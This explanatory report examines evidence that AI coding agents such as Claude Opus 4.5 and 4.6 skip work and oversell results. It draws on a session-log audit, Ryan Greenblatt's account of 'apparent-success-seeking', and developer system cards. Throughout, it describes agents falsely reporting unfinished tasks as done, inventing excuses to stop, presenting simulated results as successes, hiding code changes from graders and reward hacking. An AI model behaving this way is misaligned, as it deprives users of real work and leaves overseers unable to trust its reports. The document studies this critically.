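Stella Laurenzo filed the most detailed complaint on GitHub, a site for sharing code, before Anthropic gave its explanation. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified her from her GitHub account. The analysis behind the complaint is available as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, which Ben Vanik (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 produce from his own logs of 6,852 Claude Code sessions, with 234,760 tool calls, between 30 January and 1 April.

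| Measure | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the agent hadn't recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it can easily do damage. In Vanik's projects, for instance, the agent inserted new code between a function and the comment that described it.

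Vanik also had a script that searched the agent's last message for phrases such as "good stopping point" or "should I continue". When it found one, it blocked the agent from stopping and told it to carry on. According to the audit, this happened 173 times in the 17 days after 8 March and never before.

These numbers look like a record of the same agent getting lazier, but the dates don't fit Anthropic's account well. Reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before any of Anthropic's three changes. The estimated length of a typical block of thinking fell just as early, from about 2,200 characters at the start of February to 720 by the end of the month. It was about 560 in the first days of March and 600 after 12 March, so the lower default of 4 March left no visible mark on it. (It would leave none if the team had chosen its own effort setting.)

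The launch of Opus 4.6, on or around 9 February and inside the audit's "good" period, is a more likely cause of the February drop. A drop that came with a new model is little evidence of how an unchanged one behaves. One user in a later discussion gave Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the same reorganisation job, both with high thinking, and found that 4.6 took twice as long and went out of its way to avoid renaming files. This is only one comparison, but it supports the same explanation.

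The logs also end on 1 April, before Anthropic had reversed any of its changes, so they can't show whether the agent went back to reading more files when the old default returned. If it had, that would have been the best evidence that the setting was responsible.

The team's work changed too. In February it ran one to three sessions at a time and made 1,498 requests. In March it ran five to ten or more at a time and made 119,341 requests. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, which an agent starts to handle part of a job, such as research. If a subagent read a file and the main agent edited it, the audit might count that edit as made without reading. There is also less data from the good period. The 72 edits made without reading were 6.2% of that period's total, which implies about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 between 8 and 23 March.

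The alarm script is weaker evidence than it looks. According to Vanik's report, each phrase went into the script after a specific incident, and nobody needed such a script in the good period. The count of zero before 8 March may therefore mean only that the script didn't exist yet. Searching the February messages for the same phrases would show whether they were already appearing. The totals are also inconsistent, with 149 alarms by category and 176 by day.

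The script would also have flagged an agent that correctly reported an old bug. Its phrases include "existing bug" and "known limitation", because the team's rule was that nothing is ever a pre-existing fault. Of the 149 alarms with a category, 87 were for blaming something other than the agent's own changes or for labelling something a limitation, and some of those statements may have been true. Another 40 were for asking permission to continue, and only 18 were for stopping early.

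Two other doubts about the audit matter less. The first is that Claude Code hid the text of the model's thinking from early March, so the audit had to estimate its length from the signature, a string of characters attached to each thinking block. In the 7,146 blocks where both were visible, the length of the signature and the length of the thinking had a correlation of 0.971, so the signature is a good substitute if that relation held afterwards. The second is that Claude analysed its own logs. Anyone with the logs can repeat the count of files read, but the claim that shorter thinking caused every symptom is Claude's interpretation, and the counts don't prove it.

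The audit is decent evidence that one team's agents worked less carefully in March than in early February, but it does little to show why. According to TechRadar, Laurenzo wrote that every senior engineer on her team had similar experiences, but that doesn't show whether other teams did.

### Invented facts on turns without thinking

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied to Laurenzo and copied his answer to the forum Hacker News. He wrote that hiding the thinking affected only the display, and he attributed the shorter thinking to two settings changes. One was the lower default effort, which he dated to 3 March, a day before the date Anthropic later gave. The other was adaptive thinking, which arrived with Opus 4.6 and lets the model determine how long to think on each turn.

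About five hours later, Cherny had read five sessions from another user, all run at high effort. He wrote that the agent had produced no thinking on the turns where it invented facts, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. Neither the default effort nor the display could explain this. The agent had invented a version number for the payment company Stripe's software, the end of a commit identifier (the code that labels one saved version of a project) and a list of software packages.

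Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a later guide for developers, explains that the model assesses on each request how complex the input is and whether more reasoning would improve the answer. At high effort it almost always thinks, at medium it may skip thinking for simple queries, and at low it skips thinking for simple tasks. The effort setting affects how likely the model is to think, but doesn't guarantee a particular amount.

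Adaptive thinking requires the model to judge whether a turn needs thought before it has thought about it, so it is most likely to fail when a turn looks easier than it is. For example, an agent completing a shortened commit identifier has to look up the missing characters, because it can't work them out by reasoning. Thinking can help only by giving the model a chance to notice that it doesn't have them, and the model may skip that step because the task looks like simple copying.

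The guide also describes the judgement in terms of complexity rather than the damage a mistake could do. Even a simple one-line edit can break a whole project if it contains a wrong identifier.

Even rare misjudgements of this kind can spoil many long jobs. Suppose a job has 50 turns that need thinking, and the model has an independent 2% chance of skipping it on each one. About 64% of such jobs will include at least one turn where the model fails to think. The average amount of thinking would hardly change, so a developer monitoring only that average would not notice the problem.

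Cherny's finding is suggestive, but it comes from five sessions by one user, and he didn't say how many turns without thinking went well, so we can't tell how likely the pattern was to arise by chance. If half of all turns had no thinking, and thinking made no difference, all three fabrications would fall on such turns one time in eight. If only a tenth had none, it would happen one time in a thousand. At high effort, the share should be closer to a tenth than to half, which favours Cherny's reading. But the model doesn't skip thinking at random, and the turns where it did may have differed in other ways.

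Holding the amount of thinking constant would be a better test, and Cherny suggested a setting that does this. The user who had sent the sessions turned it on and reported similarly poor results, including a long cycle of self-corrections. Another user said the same setting made a huge difference. Neither gave measurements.

Anthropic's account of 23 April doesn't list turns without thinking among the causes. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a developer's commentary, suggests that the deletion bug may have been responsible, since a session that loses its reasoning can look like one that never had any. But the bug deleted earlier thinking without stopping the model from producing more, and the user remembered the first invented identifier from 20 March, six days before Anthropic introduced the bug. The cause of those turns is still unknown.

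Thinking is now always on at every effort level in recent models such as Opus 5.5, according to Anthropic's help pages. Anthropic's API also now reports how many thinking tokens each response used, so a team like Laurenzo's could measure the amount of thinking directly, which Vanik had to estimate from signatures.

### Why lower effort means fewer checks

The episode is good evidence that a model can work carefully or carelessly with the same weights. When an agent skipped the tests at medium effort, raising the setting would often have made it run them, so the error counts as careless under the retest. None of Anthropic's three changes involved new training, so careless work can increase without a new training incentive.

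But training still determined how the model responded to the changes. Hallie explains that Claude learned in training how to behave at each effort level, and that this behaviour is part of the weights. When Anthropic lowered the default effort level in March, it selected behaviour that training had already produced. Opus 4.7 follows the effort setting more strictly than Opus 4.6, especially at low and medium effort, and Anthropic recommends giving it an explicit checklist for tasks with several parts at low effort.

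Neither Hallie nor the April account describes the rewards that taught the model to work this way, and at least two kinds could have produced this behavior. In terms of the earlier checking illustration, training at low effort may have combined an accurate grader with a higher penalty per token (*c*). The model would then have learned to drop the checks that were least likely to find and fix a slip. Alternatively, the grader may often have missed errors in unchecked work (a low *g*). The model would then have learned to drop even useful checks wherever the grader couldn't detect their effect.

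Both kinds of training would produce an agent that skips tests at medium effort and runs them at high effort, so changing the effort setting can't show which kind an agent had. A tester could instead compare two sets of jobs, one where the agent's changes often break something the tests detect and one where they almost never do. An agent that had learned to save effort sensibly should keep running the tests in the first set and drop them in the second. If it drops them equally in both, but keeps them whenever the grader will see a log of the tests, weak grading in training is the better explanation.

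## Reports from users, researchers and developers

The session logs from Laurenzo's team show agents reading fewer files before editing, but they don't show the cause. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research proposes one in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post about his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He gave the models large research and programming projects, often in long runs where one program directs many agents and nobody is watching. The post is a heavy user's account, with many examples but few counts.

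### What Greenblatt saw

On large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 regularly left some of the work undone and then reported that it had finished. It tended to skip the harder parts, where a gap wouldn't be obvious. Its reports listed everything it had done, sometimes with rows of check marks, and played down or omitted what it had skipped. In one project, Greenblatt asked it to reproduce a paper on the reversal curse (the finding that a model trained on "A is B" often can't infer "B is A") and to test some related questions. Although he told it to be thorough, it skipped substantial parts without mentioning them.

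Greenblatt also asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for something, and to make the program interruptible. The model wrote new versions of most functions but left the program running on the old ones. It didn't make the program interruptible or do any testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it hadn't. He then told it to remove the old functions, and again it did part of the job without mentioning what it had left undone.

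The models often named a flaw only when Greenblatt asked about it. One agent built a set of questions meant to require several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. The agent presented a neat sample without comment when Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, but pointed out the problem immediately when he asked whether there were any issues. Another agent ran a script to set up new computers and got error messages, but reported that the job was done.

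These problems were worst on large, difficult tasks that a program can't easily check and that don't resemble ordinary software work. Outright cheating was most common when a legitimate step was close to a dishonest one. For example, someone developing an attack on software may reasonably simulate one part while working on another, but the models sometimes presented mostly simulated attacks as complete successes. On some groups of tasks like this, Greenblatt saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

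He also saw more cheating when he put more agents on a task, including when he had several attempt it and kept the best result. Selection alone could produce some of that increase. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of cheating, and the reviewer always prefers a cheating attempt because it looks the most successful. With eight attempts, the reviewer would then pick one that cheated 57% of the time, even though the chance of cheating on each attempt hasn't changed.

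### The workarounds

Greenblatt first gave the model standing instructions to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early, but it often ignored them. A checklist to complete before finishing helped a little. Making the model start a second agent to review the work helped more, but when the reviewer found something missing, the model often gave a reason to stop anyway. It called the gap a documented limitation, left it for future work or cited time constraints that didn't exist.

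He then added a script that kept the model working until it wrote a set sentence saying roughly that it had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. Sometimes the model wrote the sentence when it wasn't true. The script may have encouraged this, since writing the sentence was the only way to end the run. He also had to set token budgets higher than he wanted and avoid any suggestion of hurry, because the model used low budgets and time pressure as reasons to stop.

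Splitting a project into smaller tasks helped, and so did giving the unfinished parts to an agent with a fresh context. With Opus 4.6, a very thorough checklist made the results worse overall, because the model spent too long on unproductive steps. Without one, it still skipped things. His final setup mostly controls the problem but makes the work slower and more bloated.

Smaller tasks and fresh contexts give a model less to keep track of, so they should help if the errors come from a capability limit. They should also help if the model has learned to end long jobs early. The invented time constraints are harder to explain by a capability limit, unless the model is only repeating what people write when they leave work unfinished.

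The reviewing agents were sometimes lenient because of instructions from the agents whose work they were reviewing. They also trusted misleading write-ups and occasionally missed a type of cheating that Greenblatt had told them to look for. His measures solved roughly 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, and they depended on his judgement of what was going wrong.

### From behaviour to apparent-success-seeking

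Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking: the model acts so as to look as if it had done well, even at the expense of doing well. He doesn't think that it has a coherent plan to deceive or is sabotaging the work. He suspects a patchwork of habits that scored well in training, and blames mainly the way developers grade tasks that are hard to check. His reasoning, with what can be said against each step, is roughly this:

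1. The model mostly skips parts that are hard to do and hard to check. Random lapses wouldn't favour unchecked parts. But the hard parts are also where a capability limit would do the most damage, and in his projects the two largely coincide.
2. Asked whether it followed all the instructions, the model immediately says no. Greenblatt infers that it might have known at some level while it was writing the report. But it may only have worked this out when he asked.
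3. The model argues its way around instructions to continue, with excuses that contradict what he told it. This looks more like a pull towards stopping than a misunderstanding. However, he can't tell whether the model "believes" the excuses.
4. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it filled its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. That would make sense if training had penalised length, or had cut off and failed attempts that ran past the limit. Models also get worse as a conversation grows, whatever the reward.
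5. A grader that can't see a gap will reward a report that hides it. Training would then teach a model to skip the parts where it might visibly fail and to leave them out of its report. This is sound as far as it goes, but Greenblatt hasn't seen the graders.

The immediate admission is weak evidence that the model knew about the gap all along. Suppose a model that knew would admit the gap 95% of the time, and one that had to look again would admit it 90% of the time. After an admission, someone who had thought the two equally likely should be only 51% confident that the model had known. The fresh-copy test described earlier would be more informative.

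Opus 4.6 has a context window of 1 million tokens, compared with 200,000 for Opus 4.5, and tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. A better experiment could give the same model the same half-finished job and vary only how many tokens it is told remain. If the model stops sooner when told that fewer remain, it has learned to stop as the limit approaches. If the stopping point doesn't change, the length of the conversation is the more likely cause.

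One researcher who replied to the post had already produced the grading problem on a small scale. A model played a word game in which it had to link words that occur together in common phrases, and another model judged the result. Through RL, the first model learned to claim that its phrases were very common even when they weren't, and it usually didn't mention this in its thinking. Training with a grader that accepts false claims can therefore teach a model to oversell its work, though the game doesn't show that this happened with Anthropic's graders and Opus.

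### Cases Greenblatt leaves open

Greenblatt is confident about the overall pattern but much less confident about individual cases. For several cases, he gives two explanations and suspects that both contribute.

| What the models did | Limited ability or poor judgement | Learned from training |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced a hard requirement with an easier one | Didn't understand why it mattered | Had got away with this before, so didn't check |
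| Kept a flawed experiment and found a use for it | Reasonable caution about deleting work | Made earlier work look better |
| Avoided testing a program from end to end | Poor sense of how to test | Failed tests had gone with low rewards |
| Left a cheat unmentioned when reviewing others' work | Didn't see its importance, or trusted the write-up | Training hadn't taught it to raise such problems |
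| Left old functions in place after an order to remove them | Found the conversion difficult | Training had punished changing or breaking tests, and the tests used the old functions |

The last row is awkward for developers because penalising agents for tampering with tests, a common way to cheat, may also make them reluctant to change tests when the job requires it.

He also thinks that the models barely try on conceptual and writing tasks, where running a program can't show whether the work is good, and that this has partly separate causes.

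### Milder and harsher readings

An employee of an AI company who describes current models as fairly well aligned praised the post but thought it left out the good news. The employee argued that models don't scheme against their overseers or strategically cover up their mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Greenblatt agreed that they admit mistakes and, though less sure, mostly agreed that they don't strategically cover them up. On this reading, the faults are real but far from the deliberate deception that many safety researchers had feared.

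The physicist Matthew Schwartz had a worse experience when he used Claude to write a paper. He found it adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the error. When he asked for a standard uncertainty band on a graph, Claude left out one source of uncertainty because it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve to make it look nicer. By then, asking Claude to double-check for mistakes turned up nothing. A model doesn't always disclose its faults when asked, so a user who relies on asking could miss the more serious ones. Altering a plot also takes extra work, so haste alone is a poor explanation.

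Someone who runs a software security company said that when its agents find no security flaw in a customer's program, they tend to report harmless features as problems. Apparent-success-seeking would explain this well, since a list of findings looks more useful than an empty one. A simpler explanation, that a request to find flaws implies there are some, also fits well. When Greenblatt once asked an agent to look for issues in work that had none, it repeatedly asked him where the issue was.

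Others attribute the errors more to circumstances. One user found that Opus 4.5 and 4.6 began treating a task as impossible after a few setbacks. Describing small advances as progress and failing tests as useful information was surprisingly helpful. The pattern resembles self-conditioning, since telling the model "you failed again" adds to the discouraging text that it continues.

Greenblatt writes that he would consider a human colleague who worked this way pathologically dishonest. Someone replied that he might be seeing something like a hundred junior employees who each make the same beginner's mistake. The comparison is reasonable for separate sessions, because an agent starts each one without having learned from the last. It doesn't fit the asynchronous conversion, where the agent again left out work without saying so after Greenblatt had pointed out the first gap.

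He says his use of the models is unusual, and he expects far fewer problems when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary code. But a Claude Code user who commented on the post described much the same faults in fairly ordinary work. Several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke a test and then called it a "pre-existing failure", almost always without checking. It had never finished converting a function used in more than about 100 places in the program. It would also identify the proper solution to a problem, reject it because it would take too long, and apply a quick patch. When the user insisted on the proper solution, it usually took less time than the patch had.

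If the model was trading quality for speed there, the trade was a bad one by its own measure. The model may have learned how long such jobs take from text about human programmers, who do need days for a large change.

Some thought Greenblatt had been too harsh, but one commenter argued that he had understated the case. Models trying as hard as they can to do what training would reward, the commenter said, would behave just as he described. The experiments on o3 give this some support, because copies of the model from late in training did respond to what they believed about their grader. But a set of learned habits would produce the same reports, and Greenblatt's observations can't distinguish between the two explanations.

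### Pressure to use less computing

Apparent-success-seeking better explains why a model would hide unfinished work than why it left the work unfinished. If finishing had no downside, a capable model could satisfy the grader by finishing the task. Greenblatt therefore adds that training probably gave the model some reason to stop early, such as a length penalty.

Bengio thinks this happens because developers train models to solve problems without too much computing "for obvious economic reasons". He told Nolan that this implicit goal can conflict with what the user asked for. Singhal's account of developers pushing too far towards short answers leads to a similar conclusion. In the checking illustration, a high *c* makes the model stop and a low *g* lets it report that it finished.

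Neither man offered measurements or described how a particular model was trained, so their remarks can't show whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's length penalties made models check their work less or only removed padding.

### What users' reports can't show

People rarely write about an agent that did all its work. Suppose an agent does a million jobs a day and falsely reports one in 10,000 as finished. That makes 100 potential stories a day, and there would still be 100 if use of the agent grew tenfold while the error rate fell to a tenth. The press also prefers dramatic cases. Nolan describes an investor, Matt Shumer, who said that an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol, which he had given fewer safety restrictions than normal, had deleted almost all the files on his Mac. OpenAI acknowledged that such problems occurred and said it was working on them, but Nolan gives no indication of how often they happened.

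Reports from users also lack controlled comparisons. Greenblatt says he can't easily compare Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6 because his projects changed at about the time the new model came out. Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in spring 2026, which he doesn't discuss, might also have affected some of what he saw in Opus 4.6. They didn't affect Opus 4.5, where he saw the worst of the early stopping.

Motives are hard to infer from a transcript. Greenblatt writes that the models seemed "desperate to exit", but he admits to "doing a bunch of psychologizing". When he questioned one model about the time constraints it had invented, its response was that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He gives this little weight because another model could have produced the same explanation from reading the transcript. The explanation may have been accurate, but a model that tends to agree with its user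 could have given it whatever the cause.

These reports are still useful for finding faults that benchmarks can miss. The program that still ran on its old functions would have received a full score on a benchmark that checks only whether tests pass.

### What developers report

Developers can run controlled comparisons that users can't, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. OpenAI wrote in its *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) that early versions of its coding agent Codex would "often falsely claim" to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist.

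No amount of skill or care would make such a task possible, so the fault lay entirely in the report. OpenAI built training tasks with missing files or the wrong project, then penalised the model for results that didn't match its actions and rewarded it for admitting what it couldn't do. On artificial test cases of this kind, the share in which it correctly said that it couldn't complete the task rose from 15% to 85%. (The other 85% before training weren't necessarily all false claims of success.)

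This is strong evidence from a commercial product that training can change how a model reports failure, but weaker evidence about what caused the fault. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Codex of Ultimate Vibing* that a model wouldn't learn to make such claims unless training rewarded them. That is plausible, but pretraining also makes "I have completed the task" a likely way to end a reply, and the new training may have taught the model to recognise impossible tasks.

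Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub that during some training exercises it saw Claude hide code changes from the automatic grader in order to pass. To test whether models would disclose this, Anthropic gave them records of those sessions and asked for a summary of the work, without asking about the hidden changes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the changes 96.2% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, also released in September 2026, did about as well, and the other Claude models tested did worse.

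This is close to Greenblatt's complaint that models name a flaw only when asked, and the result is encouraging, but about one summary in 26 still left out the hidden changes. Summarising a finished record is also easier than reporting honestly on a long project after half a million tokens of work.

Anthropic also ran about 4,100 simulated sessions and had another model review them for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, including claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor, Sonnet 5, on seven of them and similarly on the eighth, dodging sensitive questions. Opus 5.5 did better than Sonnet 5.5 on most. Anthropic warns that the scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the reviewer scored every behaviour even in sessions where it was unlikely to come up. The scores therefore don't measure the chance of a false report on a real job.

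Reports about verification are less encouraging. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses Anthropic's examples of that model falling short of a human researcher, which include fabrication, ignoring corrections and skipping easy checks. He thinks most of them look like lying, laziness or dropping the ball. Anthropic chose the examples to illustrate shortcomings, so they show that a strong model still skips easy checks, but they don't show how often. Experts who tested Opus 5.5 on biological and chemical research for Anthropic found that it sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on abstracts.

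OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* covers a different fault, doing more than the user authorised. In one test without the usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent that stays within its authorisation may still leave work unfinished, so the improvement doesn't show whether Astra's reports are more accurate. A clarification added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication cautions that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

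*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates how often models recognise that they are being tested. It also points out that the evaluators are largely from the same model family as the model they test, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. This matters especially for overselling, because Greenblatt found that reviewing agents were easily misled by another agent's write-up.

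According to hugobowne's *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the company added 24 hours of alignment tests before it let staff use the model. The tests missed the most worrying behaviours, which appeared only in later use inside the company. Tests that miss serious misconduct can probably also miss smaller failures, such as a skipped subtask.

### Whether stronger models are more careful

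Bengio told Nolan that recent frontier models show far higher rates of misalignment than earlier ones, but Anthropic's results mostly show false reports becoming less common. Besides the improvements in Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it completed a task, and much less likely to invent or misrepresent the contents of files.

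Both could be right, because people give stronger models harder jobs, and Greenblatt finds these faults most common near the limit of what a model can do. A model could therefore improve on every fixed test while its users saw as many false reports as before. He also notes that Mythos Preview still hacked the reward in about 20% of impossible tasks when clearly told not to. Earlier models had a similar rate, although he assumes Anthropic was trying to lower it.

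More capable models aren't more honest on every test. Opus 5.5 scores slightly higher than Sonnet 5.5 on Anthropic's index of overall capability (169.12 to 167.93), but it did worse on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure will state something it believes to be false. Sonnet 5.5 in turn did worse on MASK than the older Sonnet 5. Opus 5.5 was also slightly more likely than Sonnet 5.5 to use an answer it had come across without telling the user. Anthropic described the behaviour of an earlier model, Mythos 5, as roughly comparable to that of the less capable Opus 4.8.

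The larger improvements seem to depend on what developers train for. OpenAI raised Codex from 15% to 85% by rewarding honest reports, without switching to a stronger model. Newer models usually have both more of this training and more ability, so comparing one release with the next can't separate their effects.

Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that within a year the faults he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that they would be virtually gone. Both predictions were for tasks as hard for the new models as his were for Opus 4.6, which is a stricter test than giving the new models the same tasks.

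As of October 2026, half of that year has passed. Anthropic's figures suggest progress towards the milder prediction, but its tests don't get harder as the models improve, so they can't show whether it has come true. If Opus 5.5 still relies on abstracts where it should read the papers, the stronger prediction hasn't come true yet. Greenblatt was more confident that early stopping would improve than that overselling would. He also thought similar faults would very likely persist where experts disagree and checking the work is nearly as hard as doing it. The testers of Opus 5.5 found something similar, as users without expertise in the field didn't notice its scientific errors.
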